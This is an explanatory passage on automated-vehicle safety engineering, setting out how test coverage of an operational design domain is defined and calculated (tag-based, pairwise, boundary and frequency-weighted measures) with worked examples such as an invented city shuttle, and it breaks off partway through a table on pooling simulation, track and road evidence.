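# Measuring test coverage of an operational design domain and tracking unknown objects as violations of it

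## Operational design domains and the terms used to measure testing

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated vehicle to drive, including the roads, weather, light, speed and other traffic. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 3 system drives within its ODD while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 system is also limited to its ODD but doesn't need that person, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits. A motorway pilot's ODD might consist of divided roads in dry weather, and a shuttle's might be a single route through a town centre.

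Developers test automated vehicles in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, but they cannot test every situation. They can measure coverage by listing the conditions in the ODD and recording which ones their tests have reached. The measure is more useful the better the list matches conditions on the streets, but people usually have to write the list before the vehicle has driven much there.

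### How a vehicle leaves its ODD

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, describes the ODD as the designer's model of what a car has to deal with. In *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), he gives the example of a company that plans to run cars in Las Vegas and might design them for dry weather and perhaps light rain. When it occasionally snows there, the cars are outside their ODD, even though none has left the city, broken a traffic rule or suffered a fault. A tornado or a completely new type of vehicle could have the same effect.

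An ODD violation is any event in which a vehicle operates in conditions outside its ODD, whether or not the vehicle detects it. A violation need not be anyone's fault. If a car's ODD excludes snow and the car detects snow, it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a stable condition. If it doesn't detect the snow, it will drive on as if the road were dry. Koopman would therefore measure the fraction of violations that vehicles detect, though he concedes that it is hard to build a detector for violations that the vehicle cannot detect. The fraction has to come from investigating failures and incidents afterwards, so it will probably omit undetected violations that caused no harm.

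A vehicle's operational domain is the set of conditions it actually meets, whether or not the ODD describes them. In its concept paper on ODDs, ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, criticises the common misuse of "ODD" to mean the real world. In its standard ISO 34503, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the target operational domain, which covers the conditions at the place of deployment, from the current operational domain, which covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

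The relationship between the ODD and the operational domain is less settled than the definitions suggest. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain. ISO 34503 has one passage in which the target domain is often the larger set and another in which the ODD is. I don't think either passage is exactly a mistake, because a buyer wants an ODD that covers everything on the route but usually gets one that covers less.

 

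For measurement, the conditions in an ODD description and those on a given route can be treated as two overlapping sets. The description may include conditions that never occur on the route and omit others that occur there every day. ISO expects some omissions to remain, stating that in practice an ODD definition "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" at the place of deployment.

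### Coverage and completeness

ODD coverage is the share of the conditions described in the ODD that testing has exercised, by a stated counting rule. Completeness is the extent to which the description includes what exists in the operational domain; the term can also apply to a list of scenarios or hazards. Suppose the Las Vegas company's description has two values for weather, dry and light rain, and two for light, day and night. Testing all four combinations gives 100 per cent coverage. If it then snows, coverage stays at 100 per cent because snow is not in the description. Adding snow to the ODD makes the description more complete but lowers coverage to 67 per cent, because the company has tested only four of the six combinations it now contains.

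A gap in the description can also look like a software fault, and an engineer who sees only the resulting failures may look for a bug. Koopman notes that motion control may fail because the description omits cobblestones, and that predictions of what people will do may fail because it omits groups of ten or twenty runners in formation near a military base.

ASAM argues that the completeness of an ODD can only be measured against a reference, because no one can specify every aspect of an open world beforehand. No list of possible attributes can be exhaustive, but an ODD is complete against a particular list if its writer has marked every attribute on it as inside or outside. Engineers can check that at a desk, but they need evidence from outside the list to find out what it lacks, and driving is the obvious source.

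### Writing an ODD down

The usual starting point is a taxonomy, a tree of attributes from which the developer chooses. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out such a tree for the British standards body BSI under the number PAS 1883, and its content fed into ISO 34503. Both have three main branches:

- Scenery is what does not move from place to place: zones, the drivable area with its lanes, edges and surface, junctions, bridges, tunnels and roadworks.
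- Environmental conditions are weather, particulates such as fog or dust, illumination and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

Where possible, the branches end in numerical ranges. The 2020 text suggests classing rain as light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy from 7.6 to 50, violent from 50 to 100, and a cloudburst above 100. These ranges matter because a developer who names only a higher-level attribute is claiming that the vehicle can handle everything under it, so "rain" alone includes cloudbursts.

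An ODD checklist is easy to fill in but poor at expressing dependencies, such as a top speed of 70 mph on dry roads and 40 mph in rain. Sentences can express dependencies but can omit other details. Khastgir gives the ODD of the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, in both forms. The checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the version in sentences permits them without that limit.

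Shakeri goes further and writes an ODD as a set of statements, each true or false at a given time and place. If the attributes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ take values from the sets *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, the operational domain is the product *D*₁ × … × *D*ₙ, and the ODD is the part of it where every statement is true. In Shakeri's example, a vehicle may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Three road types, with pedestrians present or absent, give six combinations, and the statements allow only one of them, with a cap on speed. The formula for the cap, *A*₃ < 60, excludes exactly 60 km/h, which the English description permits.

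Software can test a boundary like that only if it can read the ODD. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 for this purpose on 3 April 2025. The standard provides a common data model with rules for including and excluding conditions. Engineers can write the same ODD in the text format YAML, in a spreadsheet or in a scenario language, and translate between them. A program can then check whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD, which any automatic count of coverage requires. Volkswagen's autonomous-mobility affiliate MOIA America is implementing the standard, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

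The writer of an ODD must also decide how to treat conditions the description doesn't mention. A restrictive description allows only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one allows everything it doesn't exclude. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the restrictive form in its machine-readable template of the ISO 34503 tree. This is the more cautious choice, because any condition the writer forgets is left out of the ODD.

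As of late 2026, the 2023 edition of ISO 34503 is current and OpenODD is at version 1.0.0. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* has replaced the 2020 edition. It is now a guide to applying ISO 34503. It omits the content that the ISO standard superseded and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Those additions relate to the object taxonomy, which is the developer's list of the object classes the vehicle should recognise. An unknown object is one that belongs to no class on the list. Unknown objects can appear suddenly when new types of vehicle are introduced.

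### A city shuttle

An invented low-speed shuttle shows how these terms apply. Its developer has written a restrictive ODD:

| Branch | Inside the ODD | Expressly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | One 4 km route on minor roads and across a shared square; asphalt and paving | All other roads; loose surfaces |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight and dusk; dry weather and rain up to 7.6 mm/h | Night, heavier rain, snow, ice, fog |
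| Dynamic elements | Shuttle speed up to 20 km/h; cars, vans, buses, cyclists, pedestrians, dogs | Trams |

A cyclist ahead of the shuttle at noon, in rain of 5 mm/h, is inside the ODD. Snow is outside it, and because the developer knows this, the operator can watch the forecast and cancel the service, and engineers can test whether the shuttle stops when it starts to snow. A knee-high delivery robot crossing the square is in neither column of the table, because the developer never thought of delivery robots.

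Because the description is restrictive, the robot puts the shuttle outside its ODD just as snow does, but nobody has prepared a response. The software might classify the robot as a dog, or as a box that will not move. Even if the shuttle passes the robot without trouble, the encounter is an ODD violation worth recording, because it reveals a gap in the object taxonomy before anyone gets hurt. Such an event is a surprise, meaning that it results from a gap in the requirements or the ODD description rather than a fault in implementing what the developer specified. The arrival rate is the number of events of a stated kind per unit of driving. If the shuttles meet three unknown objects in 60,000 km, the rate is 5 per 100,000 km.

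### Scenarios, hazards and the safety case

A scenario adds behaviour to the conditions listed in the table. For example, the cyclist swerves around a parked van and the shuttle has to respond. A scenario category is a type of traffic situation, such as a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. Each category includes many concrete scenarios with different speeds and distances. A tag is a label on a recorded or simulated scenario that names one ODD condition, such as rain. Tags connect tests to the ODD, and ISO requires developers to analyse coverage by comparing their set of test scenarios with the ODD definition.

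A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's behaviour, such as the shuttle failing to give way to a pedestrian. The hazard log is the developer's record of identified hazards, with their causes and mitigations.

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends during a test because the human driver takes over or the system stops driving. Disengagements reveal hazards whether or not anyone predicted them, so developers can use them to check how complete the hazard log is. Hazard identification coverage is the share of these hazards that were already in the log. If disengagements revealed ten hazards and eight were already in the log, coverage would be 80 per cent.

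A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim fails.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Functional safety, the older discipline, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers vehicles that behave dangerously even when every part works, because a sensor's range is too short or the specification has a gap. The standard calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO opened the working-draft stage of a revision on 3 July 2026.

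ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle as well as the street. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between two parked vehicles. This scenario is hazardous in the sense of ISO 21448 if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously in it. The same scenario can therefore belong to area 2 for one vehicle and area 1 for another, or change areas after a software update.

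Developers try to empty area 3. A hazardous scenario moves to area 2 once they discover it, and to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the discovery with a program that generates layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags those in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary. This can expose dangerous arrangements that no engineer had thought of. But the program can only arrange objects that someone has put into the simulator, so the delivery robot would stay undiscovered until someone modelled one.

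Whether a scenario is known is separate from whether it lies inside the ODD. Snow is outside the shuttle's ODD, but the shuttle's developer knows about it. Low sun on wet paving may combine conditions that the ODD includes and still blind a camera in a way that nobody expected, which makes it an area 3 scenario inside the ODD. More testing within the ODD could find the problem with the sun if it covered enough combinations of conditions, but it would find the robot only by chance, on a real street.

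According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones meets their acceptance criteria, and define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. Developers therefore have to use numbers to answer three questions: how much of the ODD the tests have reached, which hazards revealed by disengagements were missing from the log, and how often a vehicle on the road meets something that nobody foresaw.

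## How coverage of an operational design domain is calculated

A coverage percentage is the number of items the tests have reached divided by the number the developer wants to test. Most of the work goes into deciding what to count as an item.

### From a description to a percentage

The developer starts by choosing which conditions in the ODD description to count. For the city shuttle, these might be light, rain, speed and the types of road user it meets. Light has separate values, daylight and dusk. Rain and speed are continuous, so the developer has to split them into ranges, called buckets. *Coverage*, a chapter in the documentation of ASAM's scenario language OpenSCENARIO, gives the example of a car travelling at 10 to 130 km/h, a range that splits into 12 buckets of 10 km/h each. Buckets can also differ in width. The shuttle's developer could split rainfall at 2.5 mm/h, where Khastgir's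 taxonomy separates light rain from moderate, and end the second bucket at the ODD's limit of 7.6 mm/h.

Next, a person or a program tags each recorded or simulated scenario with the conditions that held in it. Conditions can change during a scenario, so there must be a rule for deciding which ones to tag. In ASAM's language, the developer names an event at which to record the conditions, such as the start of a lane change. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) instead labels a stretch of driving as a junction if the vehicle was on a junction for at least 80 per cent of the time.

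In simulation, the tags should describe what happened in the run, which may differ from what the engineer requested. If an engineer requests rain and the simulator produces a dry street, the run should not count toward coverage of rain. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulators that generate the scene with a learned model, separately measures how often the simulator produced the requested conditions.

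The developer then counts the scenarios in each bucket and calculates the percentage of buckets that are covered. In the simplest version, which ASAM describes, a bucket is covered if it has at least one observation, so three observed values out of a possible five give 60 per cent. A developer can also set a higher target for each bucket, such as five cut-ins from the left and five from the right. ASAM leaves the calculation of the final grade outside its specification, so two tools could calculate different percentages from the same definitions. The language also lets a developer exclude values from the count. Excluding values that cannot occur is sensible, but excluding values that are merely hard to test raises the percentage too.

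### The tag-based formula

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) gives a formula for measuring coverage in collections of scenarios taken from driving data. It adopts two requirements from earlier work on testing autonomous robots, that a coverage measure should yield a percentage and that 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet these requirements because it has no upper limit, and neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

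Their measure combines tags with scenario categories:

Coverage(*n*) = (1 / (*n* |*L*| |*C*|)) Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*))

Here |*L*| is the number of tags and |*C*| is the number of categories. *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in a given category with a given tag, and the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. The developer chooses *n*, the number of scenarios required for each pair.

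Suppose a developer uses two tags, rain and night, and two categories, cut-in and pedestrian crossing, and has these counts:

| | Cut-in | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 12 | 3 |
| **Night** | 6 | 0 |

At *n* = 1, each cell with at least one scenario contributes 1, so coverage is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 75 per cent. With the same tests at *n* = 10, the cells contribute 10, 6, 3 and 0 out of a possible 40, so coverage is 47.5 per cent.

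Because the formula takes a minimum, a surplus in one cell cannot make up for a shortage in another. A thousand more cut-ins in the rain would add nothing, because that cell is already full at *n* = 10. Cut-ins on dry roads in daylight would also add nothing, because neither tag applies to them. Ten pedestrian crossings at night would raise coverage by 25 percentage points.

De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the ODD description and suggest the list in ISO 34504, a companion to ISO 34503. They treat *n* = 1 as the minimum and advise a higher value if the developer wants better statistics for each category, but they leave the exact number to other methods. They also acknowledge that full coverage may be neither possible nor necessary. For example, a cut-in is far less likely on a single-lane road, so the cell for that combination may stay almost empty however long the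 vehicle drives. Someone has to judge whether an empty cell is a gap in the tests or a combination that rarely occurs.

The same kind of count works on data other than tests. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) counts the types of road context in the recordings used to train a route planner.

### Checking the categories against driving data

The tag-based formula takes the list of categories as given, so the score doesn't fall if the developer forgets a category such as vehicles reversing out of driveways. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of coverage. Type I, which includes the tag-based measure, compares the scenarios with the ODD. Type II compares the scenarios with the driving data they came from, to check whether the categories leave parts of that data unexplained. The researchers propose three type II measures.

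Time-based coverage is the share of moments in the recording that fall within at least one scenario:

Coverage_T(*n*) = (1 / (*n* |*T*|)) Σ min(*n*, *M*(*t*))

*T* is the set of time instants and *M*(*t*) is the number of scenarios under way at instant *t*. Scenarios can overlap, for instance when the car ahead brakes while another car overtakes, and a value of *n* above 1 accounts for this.

Actor-based coverage is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|, where *A* is the set of relevant road users and *B* is the set of road users that take part in at least one scenario. The developer decides which road users are relevant, for example every vehicle that comes within 50 metres.

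A vehicle could be relevant for a long time and take part in a scenario only briefly, or only once it is far away. The actor-over-time measure allows for that:

Coverage_AT = (1 / |*A*|) Σₐ (1 / |*T*ₐ|) Σₜ min(1, *K*(*a*, *t*))

*T*ₐ is the set of instants at which actor *a* is relevant, and *K*(*a*, *t*) is the number of scenarios that include *a* at instant *t*. If a van is relevant for ten seconds and takes part in a scenario for four of them, it counts as 1 in the actor-based measure but as 0.4 in this one.

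### The HighD experiment

De Gelder and colleagues tried all four measures on HighD, a set of vehicle trajectories from drone footage of six places on German motorways, covering more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, from whose position the software describes the traffic, and assumed that it could see 100 metres in every direction. This gave 109,986 recordings, from which they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. By far the largest category was following a car at a steady speed, with 102,308 scenarios, and the smallest was merging into an occupied lane, with 819.

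With 18 tags and 10 categories, the table of counts has 180 cells. Tag-based coverage was 100 per cent at *n* = 10, because even the emptiest cell held 12 scenarios. In those scenarios, the ego vehicle changed lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while some other vehicle moved to the right. At *n* = 100, the published counts give about 96.6 per cent coverage. Nine cells hold fewer than 100 scenarios, and eight of them are in the two categories where the ego vehicle changes lane.

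The 100 per cent figure covers only the 18 tags, which describe whether the surrounding vehicles are cars or trucks, where they are, how fast they are going and what they are doing. No tag describes weather, light or the road, so a developer whose ODD includes rain could not tell from the figure whether HighD contains any.

Time-based coverage was about 75 per cent at *n* = 1. In the remaining quarter of the time instants, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that matched one of the 10 categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues had to go back to the data to establish that this gap was harmless.

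Actor-based coverage depended heavily on which area around the ego vehicle was considered. Coverage was complete for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. It fell below 100 per cent at 15 metres, because in a traffic jam that distance can include a second vehicle ahead, which has no main role in any category. It fell much further when the area included neighbouring lanes, where a vehicle counted as covered mainly when it overtook the ego vehicle or the ego vehicle overtook it. Including the area behind the ego vehicle lowered coverage again, because only one category has a main actor that can stay there throughout.

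High type II coverage can be misleading as well. Two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every instant of any recording but describe almost nothing about it. False detections of scenarios also raise the score, and missed scenarios lower it. The two types of coverage also conflict, because adding rare categories accounts for more of the driving data but creates more cells that are hard to fill with tagged scenarios.

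### Combinations and pairwise coverage

In the rain-and-night example, the developer has 12 cut-ins tagged rain and 6 tagged night. These could be 18 scenarios, none of them in the rain at night, or 12 scenarios, 6 of them in the rain at night. The tag-based formula gives the same percentage in both cases because it counts each tag separately. To find out whether anyone tested rain at night, the developer has to count the combination as a separate item.

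Cross coverage, in ASAM's language, lists every combination of two or more measurements. Crossing three measurements with 12 buckets each gives 1,728 cells. *k* conditions with *v* values each give *v*ᵏ combinations, so ten conditions with four values each give 1,048,576. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) proposes crossing the conditions with the vehicle's behaviours too. The three engineers, from the automated-truck developer Torc Robotics, list 21 behaviours, such as merging on a highway, turning left across traffic and docking at a depot. If every behaviour applied in every combination of the ten conditions, the total would pass 22 million. They cite earlier work by Amersbach and Winner that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios required statistically and the number that computers can run.

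Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests a developer needs. The most common form is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from two different conditions must occur together in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the number of pairs the tests cover divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten conditions with four values each have 45 × 16 = 720 possible pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them.

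The earlier example is small enough to write out. Weather, light and scenario category have two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair:

| Weather | Light | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Cut-in |
| Dry | Night | Pedestrian crossing |
| Rain | Day | Pedestrian crossing |
| Rain | Night | Cut-in |

Pairwise coverage is 100 per cent, and the tested pairs include rain at night. But no test has a pedestrian crossing in the rain at night, which is probably the combination that would worry a safety engineer most. Pairwise testing is based on the assumption that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. Where a third condition matters, the developer can require tests of every triple or add the missing combination by hand.

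The general form is *t*-wise coverage, which requires every combination of values for any *t* conditions to occur in at least one test. A table of tests that achieves this is called a covering array.

### Scenario classes in a tree

Many combinations of conditions are impossible, such as a lane change on a road with one lane, and including them in the denominator understates coverage. Schallau and colleagues deal with this by arranging the conditions, which they call features, in a tree, where a feature can occur only if the one above it does. Each combination the tree permits is a scenario class, and scenario class coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number permitted.

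The number of classes is calculated from the leaves of the tree up to the root. The counts for alternatives are added, the counts for features that must all be present are multiplied, and an optional feature with nothing beneath it doubles the count. For example, a tree might have two road types, single-lane and multi-lane, with an optional lane change under multi-lane only, and two kinds of weather. A single-lane road gives one class and a multi-lane road gives two, so there are three road classes. Multiplying by two for the weather gives six. Treating road type, lane change and weather as independent binary choices would give 2³ = 8 classes, including two that the tree excludes because they have a lane change on a single-lane road.

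Schallau and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They ran 100 simulations of five minutes each, with random maps, weather and times of day and up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They analysed each run once from each vehicle's position, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving data. The simulator supplied the exact position of every object, which sensors on a real road do not.

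They classified the same segments with the full tree and with parts of it:

| Features in the tree | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different environmental conditions | Over 90% |
| Behaviour in relation to other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes and signs with other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

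Every class in the tree for roads, lanes and signs had occurred after 12,233 segments, so the other 101,534 did not raise its coverage. In the full tree, 3,702 classes never occurred, partly because ordinary traffic repeats the same situations. In the version that combined roads with other road users, about three quarters of all segments fell into 15 of the 175 observed classes.

A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be much use, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a yield sign with heavy traffic or overtaking with a red light. The first pair was missing because the three maps contained only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road that heavy traffic seldom reached. A new map would fill that gap faster than more hours on the same maps.

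### Coverage of the boundaries

A test anywhere in a bucket's range fills the bucket, so coverage can be complete without a test near the limit of the ODD. If the shuttle's developer has a bucket for rain between 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h, a test at 3 mm/h fills it as well as a test at 7.5 mm/h. But the shuttle has to change its behavior at the ODD's limit of 7.6 mm/h. It should drive at 7.5 mm/h and stop or not set out at 7.7 mm/h.

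Boundary coverage counts the edges of the ranges, so a full score needs a test at both edges of every range. For *k* ranges there are 2*k* edges, so ten ranges need only 20 items, far fewer than the number of combinations. But the ranges also have 2ᵏ corners, where every condition is at a limit at once. Ten ranges have 1,024 corners, and testing each edge separately would leave most of them untested. ASAM's default buckets for large numerical values partly apply boundary coverage, with one bucket for the minimum, one for the maximum and three in between.

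Software companies have begun to offer this as a product. *ODD boundary coverage* (Learnout, 2026), a talk given on 4 November, presented a tool from the company Deontic that looks for gaps and redundant tests and generates scenarios that cross the limits of the ODD. The tool can also infer the ODD from existing tests. This could help a developer with a large test suite and no written ODD, but the resulting percentage is hard to interpret because the inferred ODD is likely to omit the same conditions as the tests.

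Some boundaries lie inside the ODD, at points where the right response changes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) examines an emergency manoeuvre at a T-junction in 1,880 simulations that varied the vehicle's speed, the time to collision and the friction of the road. An intermediate mode, between the situations that called for braking and those that called for steering away, occupied only 1.9 per cent of the feasible parameter space. Fifty tests at random points would have about a 38 per cent chance of missing a region of that size. The study reports 100 per cent coverage of the parameter space, against 1 per cent or less for traditional methods, but that space covers only three parameters at one junction.

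### Weighting by real-world frequency

All the measures so far give a common condition and a rare one the same weight. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain Driven Coverage for the Safety Argument*, proposed weighting them by how often they occur. The developer needs a probability distribution for each parameter of a scenario, such as the speed of an approaching car, from traffic recordings or another source. Each test value represents a section of the distribution, and it contributes the probability of that section:

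Pr(*x*ₐ ≤ *X* ≤ *x*_b) = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *x*ₐ to *x*_b

The contributions then add up to a coverage figure for each type of scenario and for the ODD as a whole.

Suppose 63 per cent of a vehicle's driving hours are on dry days, 27 per cent on dry nights, 7 per cent on rainy days and 3 per cent on rainy nights. A developer who has tested everything except rainy nights has covered three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent. If each combination is weighted by its share of driving hours, coverage is 97 per cent.

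Which figure is better depends on how risky the omitted driving is. If an hour of driving in the rain at night were twenty times as dangerous as any other hour, the missing 3 per cent of driving would account for about 38 per cent of the total risk. Frequency weighting therefore reflects what a passenger will usually experience, but it is a poor guide to what may injure them. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists exposure, the likelihood of encountering a scenario, as a metric separate from coverage. Keeping the two separate seems wiser, since an engineer can then see that a combination of conditions is both rare and untested.

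Another weakness of the method is that one test can represent a section of any width, so a single test in the middle of the whole distribution would give 100 per cent coverage. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), who invented the method, point out in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* that one developer could claim total coverage after coarse testing, while another with slightly lower coverage had tested much more finely. They therefore limit the variance within each section, a measure of how far the real values lie from the test value that represents them.

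The test values come from *k*-means clustering, a standard method that groups nearby values and takes the centre of each group. The total variance is *V* = *W* + *B*, where *W* is the variance within groups and *B* is the variance between their centres. The traffic fixes *V*, so lowering *W* means each test value is closer to the situations it represents. For a parameter spread evenly from 0 to 1, one test leaves a variance of about 0.083, and ten evenly spaced tests leave about 0.0008 in each section.

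Weissensteiner and Stettinger tried this on two types of encounter at one intersection in a public traffic dataset. Using the recorded distributions instead of evenly spread values, they needed 83 per cent fewer tests for one type and 76 per cent fewer for the other to reach the same variance. They also suggest an acceptance rule that sets minimum coverage at 1 − 1/(250*r* + 10), where *r* is the remaining uncertainty. At *r* = 0.02, the minimum is 93.3 per cent. The rule sensibly requires higher coverage when testing is coarser, but the numbers 250 and 10 are only illustrative.

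Their figure depends on how the vehicle performs as well as how much testing the developer has done. De Gelder and colleagues' tag-based formula counts scenarios in a database, regardless of how an automated vehicle would handle them. Anyone comparing two coverage percentages therefore needs to know whether each counts failed tests.

### The ODD as a probability distribution

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, September 2026) goes further and attaches probabilities to the whole ODD description. Wiesbrock argues that an obstacle detector trained by machine learning will always make some mistakes, so a single failed test doesn't show that it is defective. Only an error rate over many tests is informative, and that rate depends on the mix of tests.

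Wiesbrock illustrates this with software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Both testers have complete coverage because each tested both animals. With cats and dogs in the proportion found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

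Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial testing as a basis for statements about quality because a pairwise test suite contains rare pairs far more often than they occur on the road, so its pass rate does not estimate the pass rate in service. This criticism is sound, but it doesn't apply to using pairwise tests to find combinations that make the vehicle fail.

Wiesbrock's alternative is a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. An ontology is a formal description of the things in the ODD, their attributes and their relations, and it divides the domain into cells. A PEON adds a probability for each cell. These probabilities can be represented by a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each condition given the conditions it depends on. The network's tables grow quickly, and adding one new type of weather can force the modeller to revise many of them. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller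 only for the overall frequency of each condition and for functions that describe how conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm computes the full network from these.

Dependencies between conditions matter. If it rains during 10 per cent of driving hours and 30 per cent of driving hours are at night, rain at night could make up anything from 0 to 10 per cent of driving hours. The figure is 3 per cent only if rain and night are independent. Separate frequencies, like separate tags, do not show how the conditions combine, so the modeller has to get this information from weather records or make an assumption.

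A tester can use the finished model to draw test cases in realistic proportions, reweight old results that had the wrong mix, check whether training data are balanced and calculate when to stop testing. By the usual binomial calculation, 299 representative tests without a failure would support a claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the model assigns the wrong probability to rain at night, the tests are not representative and no longer support that claim.

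Wiesbrock uses automatic trains as the worked example. A railway has a complicated environment, but the track is fixed and the operator knows where the signals and crossings are. The probabilities for a city street would be harder to establish and would change more often.

### Whether the percentage depends too much on the chosen tags

The most serious objection to all these measures is that the developer can change the result without running another test. Schallau and colleagues calculated coverage ranging from 26 to 100 per cent from the same driving data by changing the features. Changing the ranges into which values are grouped also changes the result. Tests at 35, 62 and 95 km/h cover three of ASAM's 12 speed buckets, or 25 per cent. If the developer makes the buckets 40 km/h wide, there are only three, and the same tests cover 100 per cent.

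One answer is to take the choice away from the developer. Standard tags, such as those in ISO 34504, give different companies the same vocabulary, although each company still has to choose its categories and *n*. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a fixed scheme to compare programs that generate test scenarios. Its ODD Coverage Score is

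100 × (1/6) Σ *a*ₖ

where each *a*ₖ is a mark from 0.10 to 1.00. The six marks are for road types, vulnerable road users, the complexity of the road layout, the complexity of interactions, how far a user can control the scenarios, and the variety of regional traffic rules. Everyone who applies the scheme faces the same criteria, but the criteria are still somebody's choice. Regional rules count for as much as pedestrians and cyclists, weather and light have no mark of their own, and the worst possible program scores 10 per cent.

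Engineers can also test their choice of categories and ranges against evidence. Type II coverage can show that the categories leave some driving data unexplained, as it did for a quarter of the data in HighD. The variance limit identifies ranges that are too wide. Wiesbrock proposes using a uniformity hypothesis to decide when to stop dividing the ODD. The hypothesis assumes that any case in a cell is as good as any other for judging the system. If the shuttle brakes reliably at 3 mm/h of rain and poorly at 7 mm/h, a range that includes both is too wide. The rule is attractive because it ties the ranges to the vehicle's behaviour, but engineers can check the hypothesis only by running more tests inside the cell than coverage requires.

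Frequency weighting makes coverage less sensitive to how a developer divides a range. Splitting an untested range into ten lowers the unweighted figure, because one empty bucket becomes ten, but doesn't change the weighted figure. Splitting a range that contains a single test lowers both, because the weighted figure still depends on how much driving each test is allowed to represent.

*WM-Cov* reports coverage alongside the number of valid failures, the number of distinct kinds of failure, the errors that came from the simulator and the testing budget, instead of giving a single score. It argues that many failures with low coverage may all be of one narrow kind, and that high coverage without a check on validity may reward implausible scenarios. Reporting these measures separately makes the results harder to manipulate than a single percentage, but also harder to compare.

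These answers only partly meet the objection, because percentages from two developers are still not comparable unless both used the same tags, ranges, categories and *n*. For one developer who fixes those choices before testing and records every later change, the percentage is a fair measure of progress. The list of empty cells is even more useful, because engineers can use it to choose what to test next. Shinde and colleagues describe how much coverage is enough as an active area of research, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the thresholds to future work.

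These measures leave out any condition missing from the ODD description, such as the shuttle's delivery robot. De Gelder and colleagues describe the extent to which an ODD covers the actual operating conditions as a separate problem, which their formulas do not measure.

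## Combining simulation, test-track and road evidence

The coverage formulas count a scenario the same way whether it occurred on the road, on a test track or in simulation. Most developers use all three, so a single coverage percentage can hide where the evidence came from.

Suppose that the counts in the rain-and-night example came from roads and a test track. They gave 47.5 per cent coverage at *n* = 10, with no pedestrian crossing at night. The developer now runs 21 simulations to fill the gaps:

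| | Road | Track | Simulation | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain, cut-in** | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
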